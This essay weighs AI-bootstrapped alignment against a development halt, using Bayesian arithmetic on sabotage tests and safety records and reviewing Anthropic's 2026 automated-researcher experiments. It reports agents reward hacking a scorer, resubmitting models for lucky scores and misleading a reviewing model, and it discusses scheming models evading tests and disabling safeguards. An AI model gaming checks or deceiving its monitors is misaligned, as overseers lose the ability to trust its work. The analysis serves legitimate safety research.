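# Judging AI-bootstrapped alignment: which observations should raise or lower confidence in it

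## The two kinds of plan and what each needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers today work on it mostly by trial and error. They train a model, watch what it does, and train it again when it misbehaves. The problem is harder for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and warfare. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and trial and error may not work on one, because it could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected its aims, and because people may be unable to judge work so far beyond their own.

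*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a model as *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A model that cheats on a coding test to get a better score has misbehaved, but it isn't necessarily scheming. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. This kind of alignment failure matters especially here because, under either definition, a scheming model has reason to look harmless during testing, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

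Plans for reaching superintelligence safely, or for avoiding it, fall into two groups. In the first, AI-bootstrapped alignment, each generation of AI systems does the research that aligns the next, stronger generation. Plans in the second group do not rely on the judgement of any AI system short of superintelligence. Their supporters would halt development, leave alignment research to humans, or accept a powerful system only with a proof that it is safe.

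### AI-bootstrapped alignment

The best-known early statement of the plan came in March 2022 from Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI. On his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, using the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth having. His version was an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research that aligns its successors. It could do this without being smarter than the best human experts, by working faster than they do and trying many ideas in parallel. Leike thought that judging an alignment idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best from an enormous number of machine proposals. He also saw the main drawback, which is that day-to-day alignment research looks a lot like the research that makes AI stronger, so a system that automates one will probably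 automate the other at about the same time.

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, with a "Superalignment" team to be led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) summarised the team's goal as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem, within four years. The team lasted ten months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, reports in *The Problem* that OpenAI disbanded the team after mass resignations, and that Leike accused the company of severely under-resourcing it. This is poor evidence on whether the method works, since the team never got as far as having an automated researcher to try, but it is better evidence on whether a company in a race will fund the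 method.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the fullest case for the plan. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher bar, defining it as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people work out by themselves how to build one. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and then continue with its help. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people can manage the humans-only path, they can also build the MVP, though the reverse may not hold.

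That argument is sound, but it addresses only what people could achieve, and an achievable route can still be the more dangerous one. Carlsmith himself acknowledges the main reason for worry. When a colleague hands over research, the reader usually has good grounds to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Those grounds are harder to establish for an AI, so the reader has to rely more on judging the work itself.

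How well people can check alignment research depends on its type. Some of it tries to improve a number, such as the rate of cheating on tests. Much of it resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics eventually expose bad ideas. Conceptual research, as Carlsmith calls it, has neither kind of check. People can only judge by thinking and arguing whether a list of dangers is complete or a safety argument holds together, and fields that depend on this, such as philosophy and futurism, have a much worse record than physics. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then devoting a huge amount of it to finding better ways of checking conceptual research. One such experiment would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties could use the model to arrive at them.

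The plan would be circular if building an alignment MVP took more new conceptual research than humans could do alone, because it would then need an alignment MVP to build one. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that it won't, and much of his case depends on this. He also has to deal with scheming. Early research-grade models may not be schemers, or developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming. If neither holds, developers might still get useful work from schemers by checking it very strictly, which he finds frightening and would accept only as a stopgap.

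Bowkis and colleagues, who are critical of the plan, describe its mechanics most exactly. They number the generations of AI agents and set out a chain:

1. Developers build Agent 0, which can write code and run alignment experiments, and confirm that it is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1.
3. The humans and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
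4. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2.
5. Humans delegate more of the research at each round, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

The hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough for Agent N to manage the research that Agent N+1 requires. Let q₁ be the probability that the first step succeeds, q₂ the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. As an illustration, ten steps at 0.99 each give about 0.90, and ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. Smaller gaps should make each step safer, but they also mean more steps. The probabilities can also change along the chain. Good tools from one generation could make the next step safer, and one undetected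 schemer could ruin every step after it.

The chain can break in several ways. A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research. The research could also contain unintended errors that nobody notices. Or the agents and humans could fail to find a way to align the next model. In that case they would at least know they had failed, but knowing helps only if the developers are able to stop.

The strongest argument for bootstrapping is speed. If AI systems come to do most of the work of making AI stronger, safety research that still depends on a small number of human experts will fall behind, unless the problem turns out to be easy or governments hold development back for a very long time. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on either, so he wants safety research to run at machine speed too. This argument depends on the alternatives being weak, so it loses force if a long halt is more achievable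 than he believes.

### Plans that avoid trusting intermediate AI

MIRI was among the first organisations to treat alignment as a technical problem, more than twenty years ago. It now believes the problem is not on track to be solved in time. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

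*The Problem* gives roughly this version of the argument. Long and difficult tasks demand persistence, so AI that is good at them will keep steering towards its goals around whatever stands in the way. Shutdown and retraining stand in the way of almost any goal, so a capable enough system will act to prevent them. Developers cannot simply give the system goals that would make this harmless, because they grow neural networks by training and have no method for giving a network a particular goal or verifying that it has one. Many of the worst problems will also not show up in weaker systems. MIRI concludes that developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try", and that human extinction is the default outcome. Its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. That figure is a judgement by people who have thought about the question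 for a long time, not the result of a calculation, and it deserves only as much weight as the steps above.

MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. In May it restated its view that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI 2026). As a first step, it asks governments for an "off switch". Governments would identify who is doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree beforehand who can order a shutdown. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers compared this course with several others, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. They concluded that every course except the off switch and halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

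The best argument for halting is that some mistakes leave no chance to try again. Testing an AI where it has no real chance to take over may reveal little about what it would do where it has one. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching him play a board game. If the world would lose some decades of benefits by halting unnecessarily, but lose everything by misplacing its trust, then halting makes sense even if disaster is much less likely than MIRI thinks. But this argument assumes that everyone keeps to the halt, and as MIRI points out, a cautious project that stops on its own does nothing to stop an incautious one.

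MIRI considers it unsound to plan on using unaligned AI to align superintelligence. *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (Rogero, 2025) argues that an AI better than the best human experts at alignment research would spend its time thinking about the motives of AI systems, and would very likely notice that its own differ from what people want. Rogero doubts that there is a level of ability at which an AI could solve alignment but not yet rebel. If there is one, he expects competing companies to rush past it.

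Defenders of bootstrapping answer that the first useful AI researchers need to be only slightly better than top experts, and that such systems may be far easier to align than a superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that in April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming, and that the first automated researchers will probably resemble those models if powerful AI comes soon. He also expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be capable of expert-level alignment research. This last point does not answer Rogero's objection, because it implies only that research ability arrives no later than the ability to take over, and bootstrapping with untrusted systems needs it to arrive clearly earlier. This timing matters much less if the systems are aligned, so the dispute depends on whether developers can align a roughly human-level automated researcher with something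 like present methods.

A halt does not solve alignment by itself. Unless humanity gives up superintelligence for good, researchers still have to do that work, and MIRI thinks it could easily take several generations of them. Some supporters of a halt would also enhance the researchers. Carlsmith lists brain-computer interfaces, other biological interventions and whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer). Enhanced humans would plausibly start out with human values, which nobody can assume of an AI. But the biological methods are slow, and emulation does not exist. Carlsmith expects that developing it quickly would itself require help from AI.

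Under the remaining plan, developers would run a powerful system only once they had a machine-checked proof that it meets a written safety specification. Nobody would have to trust the proof's author, because a small, well-understood program could check the proof even if a scheming AI wrote it. People would still have to trust the specification, and writing down what "safe" means is much harder for a system acting in the world than for a sorting program.

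### What has to be true for each plan to work

Bootstrapping requires four things, and it can fail if any one of them does. The rival plans require political will, enforcement and, unless the halt is permanent, a way to solve alignment without strong AI. The table lists the indicators for each need. An indicator is an observation that is more likely if a plan would work than if it would fail.

| Plan | What it needs | Indicators |
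|---|---|---|
| AI-bootstrapped alignment | A first generation that does not sabotage the research | Sabotage tests; real incidents; whether models' written reasoning stays readable |
| AI-bootstrapped alignment | Research good enough to solve the problem | Results of research agents on alignment problems with a score |
| AI-bootstrapped alignment | Humans able to tell good research from bad | Errors that reviewers miss in agents' work on problems without a score; success of auditing tools at finding known faults in models |
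| AI-bootstrapped alignment | Enough time between generations | How fast AI is speeding up its own development; slowdowns by companies |
| Rival plans | Political will | Laws, treaties and company commitments to slow or stop |
| Rival plans | Enforcement | Whether inspectors could detect forbidden training runs and track the chips |
| Rival plans | A research route without strong AI | Human progress in understanding models; formal verification of larger and more realistic systems |

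The two plans can be combined. Carlsmith calls restraint on AI development extremely important even if automated research succeeds, since a slowdown gives each generation longer to work on the next. With an off switch, developers who discover that they cannot align Agent N+1 could stop without handing the lead to somebody less careful. Automated research that falls well short of solving alignment might still find evidence of danger that helps bring about a halt. But the plans also conflict in places. While it lasts, a ban on stronger models stops the chain at whichever agent exists when the ban takes effect. Carlsmith also concedes that talk of using AI for safety could give companies an excuse to push ahead with dangerous development.

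The plans share some needs, so a single observation can help or hurt both. Better tools for seeing inside models would help human researchers as well as the people who supervise automated ones. If AI begins to speed up its own development sharply, bootstrappers will have less time between generations and diplomats less time to agree on a treaty. Both plans also need the ability to recognise good research, although the table lists it under bootstrapping. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could pick out the solutions that work, because so few experts can tell which ones do, and that is as much a problem for human-only research as for AI research. A serious act of sabotage by an AI system, however, would count against bootstrapping but might well make governments readier to agree to a halt.

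## How one observation should change confidence

An indicator is useful only if a reader can work out roughly how far a given result should move them. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a rule equivalent to this:

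odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)

P(E | H) is the probability of observation E if hypothesis H is true. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H). A ratio above 1 raises confidence in H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. For a positive medical test, the ratio is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do.

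People with very different opinions of H can often agree on the likelihood ratio, because it depends only on how probable E would be if H were true and if H were false. That makes the ratio the best thing to argue about when a new result comes out.

### A test that a schemer can usually pass

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model by giving it an opportunity to sabotage a research task. A loyal model passes with probability 0.95 rather than 1 because its honest mistakes occasionally look like sabotage. A scheming model that recognises tests passes with probability 0.80.

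A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A reader who began at even odds should be about 54% confident that the model is loyal. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, which lowers the same reader's confidence to 20%. Someone who began at 90% would rise to 91% after a pass and fall to 69% after a failure.

In practice, only a failure on a test like this would change confidence much. The test is still worth running because a failure would matter a great deal, but a developer who presents a pass as strong evidence of loyalty overstates it. A pass is stronger evidence if schemers find the test harder to recognise. If disguising the test better cut schemers' pass rate to 0.30, a pass would raise confidence in the model's loyalty from 50% to 76%. Repeating the original test helps less than one might hope, because a schemer that recognises it once will probably recognise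 it again.

Before a test, the reader's expected confidence after it should equal their current confidence. Starting from 50%, the reader should expect a pass with probability 0.875, which would raise confidence to 54.3%, and a failure with probability 0.125, which would lower it to 20%. The average is 0.875 × 54.3% + 0.125 × 20%, or 50%. This is true of every test. As *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

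So nobody can reasonably expect in advance that new evidence will move their confidence in a particular direction. Carlsmith described a common violation in 2023. Many people who had not worried about AI risk become much more worried after they try a new model such as GPT-4 and are impressed. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but if they had, they should have been worried already. Likewise, a reader who is sure that next year's automated researchers will make them confident in bootstrapping should already be confident in it.

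A critic of bootstrapping makes a mistake if he counts both failed tests as evidence of scheming and passed tests as evidence that the schemer is good at hiding. Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches, saw their accusers reason this way. If a woman fled, they took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had detained her. A model's skill at hiding is a good reason to give a pass little weight, but a pass can raise the critic's confidence that the model is scheming only if a failure would lower it.

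### Comparing one plan with another

A result can be informative about a plan and still be no help in choosing between plans. For that, the reader needs a different ratio, with the rival hypothesis in place of "not H":

P(E | bootstrapping would work) ÷ P(E | a halt would work)

The ratio of the two plans' probabilities changes by exactly this factor. This holds even though both plans might succeed or both might fail.

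Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gives bootstrapping a 40% chance of working and a halt a 30% chance. The reader then sees evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, which leaves less time for either plan, and lowers bootstrapping to 20% and the halt to 25%. Both plans now seem less likely to work than before, but the halt seems more likely to work than bootstrapping. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* makes the general point that evidence against two hypotheses can still favour one over the other.

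Good news can also leave the comparison between the two plans unchanged. If better tools for seeing inside models, which both plans could use, raised their chances of success by the same proportion, that would be no new reason to prefer either plan.

### Reading a published result

It is best to decide what a result will mean before it arrives, because afterwards almost anyone can interpret it as what their own side expected. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes an experiment that would suit a threshold chosen beforehand. Its author had proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs in a blind test to see whether they caught the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch complex ones easily. The author now thinks the research agenda mostly doesn't work in its current form, but the experiment is still a good example.

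Suppose somebody runs a version with twenty planted flaws, and a reader decides beforehand that fewer than twelve catches will count against human supervision. The reader might estimate that a score below twelve has a probability of 0.10 if people can supervise this kind of research and 0.60 if they can't. If the reader starts out 50% confident that people can, a score below twelve would lower that confidence to 14%, and a score of twelve or more would raise it to 69%. This test is a better indicator than the sabotage test above because either result could change confidence substantially.

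The level of a result and its trend are also separate pieces of evidence. If auditors find 40% of the faults that colleagues hid in a model, up from 10% a year earlier, the audits are still too unreliable to depend on. The trend bears on whether they will be good enough in time, provided that the models and faults were comparable in both years. But AI systems get better at most things every year, and critics of bootstrapping expect this as firmly as its supporters do, so improvement by itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be stronger evidence if the auditors were improving faster than the models' ability to hide things from them.

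A favourable result is weaker evidence if the developer chose it from several experiments. Suppose a favourable result has a probability of 0.80 if a safety method works and 0.40 if it doesn't. If the developer ran only one experiment, a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 67%. If the developer instead ran five independent experiments and published one that came out well, the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, if the method works, and 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92, if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.08, and the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to just 52%.

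Readers seldom know how many experiments a developer ran or whether it published only the favourable results, so a promise to publish every result is valuable if the developer makes it before starting. If the results then don't appear, that is some evidence that they were bad. An unfavourable result that a developer publishes about its own model usually doesn't need to be discounted for selective publication, since most companies would rather have left it out.

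### Whether weak systems are evidence about strong ones

All of this assumes that the test is on the right system. As MIRI's board-game comparison suggests, an AI with no chance to take over may not show what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky (2026) similarly argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

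Yudkowsky's main engineering example is NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. Its engineers could draw on earlier probes, ground tests and exact knowledge of the relevant physics. They lost contact with it after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky thinks the step from today's models to a superintelligence is far bigger than the step from a test chamber to space, and that AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood its probe.

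The usual reply is that developers can extend trust in small steps. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) focuses on the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. A failure then would be irreversible, but this alone does not make it likely. A sip from a new bottle of water is also irreversible if the water contains a deadly poison. People sometimes get a hard technical project right the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning from less dangerous situations that are similar enough.

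Carlsmith later described one way to do this with AI. Suppose people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train a model on level 1 and check how it does on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Developers could extend a model's access and responsibility in much the same way. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes additional safeguards that let developers notice a misaligned model and correct course after they have built or deployed it.

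Safeguards can't correct a mistake that disables them. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further updates. A misaligned AI might disable its safeguards on purpose.

A series of small steps without disaster is also only weak evidence of safety. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers two theories about sending new types of weapon to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type carries a 2% chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Starting from even odds, three deliveries without a launch lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5%, and it would take 35 to lower it to about a third. The same arithmetic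 applies to a series of AI releases that each carry a small risk of disaster. If the danger is a schemer that waits until it can win, the uneventful releases before that point have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they should not change confidence.

The dispute is over how much developers learn from weak systems. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one participant asked whether they learn enough, since nobody sensible denies that they learn something. Another participant, Sam Marks, thinks that work with less capable AIs can substantially change the overall probability of catastrophe. The size of that change depends partly on how long developers have with those systems and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks had argued earlier that models may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it.

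Suppose the hypothesis is that a line of models will still be safe once it is strong enough to take over, and the observation is that it has a clean record while it is weak. Both sides could agree that a line that will be safe later probably has a clean record now. They disagree about how often a line that will become dangerous also has a clean record now, so they assign different likelihood ratios to the observation. The table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds.

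| View | P(clean record) if safe later | P(clean record) if dangerous later | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | Confidence after a clean record | Confidence after a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little carries over from weak to strong | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 51% | 42% |
| Much carries over | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% | 8% |

Each side's assumptions also determine how much a bad record should lower its confidence, as the last column shows. An optimist who relies on clean records must take a bad one very seriously. A pessimist who dismisses clean records because weak systems are too different from later ones can't easily treat misbehaviour in weak systems as damning. To do so consistently, he must think that a line that will be safe later almost never misbehaves early. For example, if the 0.95 in the first row were 0.999, a bad record would lower confidence to about 1%.

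The type of failure probably determines which row is closer to the truth. A model that cheats for a higher score or flatters its users gains nothing by waiting, so those faults should show up while it is weak. Scheming may not, because a schemer has a reason to wait until it is powerful. Carlsmith accepts that checking level 2 to learn about level 3 doesn't work on schemers, which can manipulate the evidence. He also considers the objection that nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over. He replies that people predict untested behaviour all the time. For example, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. That is a fair answer if nobody suspects Bob of hiding his intentions, but we don't know whether an AI is hiding its own. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore strong evidence about powerful ones only if there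 is separate evidence against scheming, preferably evidence the model cannot easily fake, such as an inspection of its internal workings.

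## Research agents on alignment problems with a score

Bootstrapping needs AI systems that can do useful alignment research. The simplest test is to give them a problem with a numerical score, so that nobody has to judge the quality of their ideas. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two large experiments of this kind in 2026. In both, copies of Claude worked as automated alignment researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human help.

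### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The first experiment, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns a task from the judgements of a weaker one. This imitates the position people will be in if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. The weak teacher makes mistakes, and researchers hope the strong student will learn the intended task without copying them.

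Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher's score)

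The strong ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% with only the teacher's help has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the method scores 0.75. A method scores 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student reaches the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. Without starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. Two people working eight-hour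 days for a week put in 112 hours, so the agents had far more time than the humans.

The agents also reward hacked, meaning they exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that and ignore the teacher. On a task of judging whether programs were correct, agents simply ran them. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by luck. Others submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and learned the right answer from which version scored higher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked these exploits, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

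Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacks. The 0.97 is still problematic because the agents could check their score as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods using the same test that measured them, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Results on new kinds of data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The second method tested scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on code.

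The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the model's score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the trial up badly, because they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences. A single failed transfer is weak evidence against automated research, but developers need methods that transfer to real models, and this experiment provides no evidence of such transfer.

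Weak-to-strong supervision matters more to bootstrapping than most scored problems do. If agents found a method that worked in general, developers could use it to train other agents on research that nobody can score. A method that works on chat and maths, and partly works on code, is a first step towards a general one.

### Ten known faults in small models

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten alignment failures, agents had to find a way to train it out of a small model with two to seven billion parameters. Researchers can already measure all ten failures with public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

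Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of Claude or any larger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

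The agents were trying to raise a score built from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program worked out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 of the three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. One that closes 0.90, 0.90 and 0 scores zero, so an agent can't score well by fixing two benchmarks and neglecting the third.

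| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request if somebody disguises it | 67% |
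| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
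| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues checked the methods in three further ways. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the model trained with the top method outscored the untrained model on all ten. They ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw bad behaviour out of another, and the trained models did better on almost every failure. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. The largest of those models had only 14 billion parameters.

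They also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing a score, whereas the agents had about 150 attempts per failure and learned from each one. On three failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which suggests that first attempts seldom work. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that attempts have become cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage and a human costs $150 an hour.

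According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. The first figure averages the agents' best results over several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The summary also reports that Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which is a much fairer comparison.

Starting from human ideas did not help either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. That result is for problems that already have benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper about using agents to create benchmarks, reports that people still play a pivotal role in creating them, mainly by coming up with ideas. If both results hold, agents can already do much of the work of improving a safety score, but they still need people to decide what to measure.

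### How far to trust the scores

The figures in the table are probably too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the method's true value. The actual error is probably smaller, because the methods weren't equally good. The hidden-benchmark results for the top methods avoid this problem, since nobody used those results to choose the methods.

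The hidden benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that a method can do well on one without working in general. In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, a team of agents worked against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the one that the main experiment had kept hidden. But it closed only 2% on a third benchmark, and on a fourth the model got worse (−12%). Training against several benchmarks at once makes such a failure less likely, but a method can still miss versions of a fault that none of them covers.

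The check on general abilities was also loose. It rejected a method only if the model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. With a few hundred questions per test, it missed any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but ten out of ten is less likely to be, because ten fair coins all land tails only about once in a thousand tries. The results aren't fully independent, since they use the same questions and some share a starting model, but the most likely explanation is that the methods usually did some damage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve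 general capability.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues tested for this in week-long runs on two larger models, where agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. On the smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method scored 22 out of 100. They rejected another method that scored 48 because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. A developer without that check would have reported more than twice the safety gain and shipped a less useful model.

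Even an accurate benchmark score is only a proxy for how a model behaves in use, and the audits roughly test how good a proxy it is. They rate behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the distance to a perfect rating and close to the 79% measured on the benchmarks. For deception, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the distance, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in the audit as the winner. The scales are not strictly comparable, because an audit judges the worst moment of a hostile conversation, and Chen and colleagues made this detailed comparison for only two failures. Still, closing 82% of a "deception gap" on benchmarks doesn't show that the model is now mostly honest.

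### Cheating by the agents

After each run, an AI monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

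This is much more reassuring than the April experiment, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught half, the true rate was almost 5%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. *Aligning Autoresearch* gives some reason for doubt, because current research agents did not locate hacks well enough on HackBench, the benchmark it introduces.

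The low rate is also almost no evidence about scheming, because a scheming model would have good reason to do this kind of work honestly, especially on a small model it has no stake in.

### A weaker Claude training a stronger one

In the main experiment a strong model fixed weak ones, whereas bootstrapping requires weaker models to align stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability tests into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158.

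Sonnet 5 was allowed to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

This result comes closest of any in the two studies to what bootstrapping needs, and it is encouraging that so little data had such a large effect. But the comparison with the released model favours Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and that figure is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's own training also has to deal with far more than ten failures. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure excludes whatever the early version had already learned from its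 previous training.

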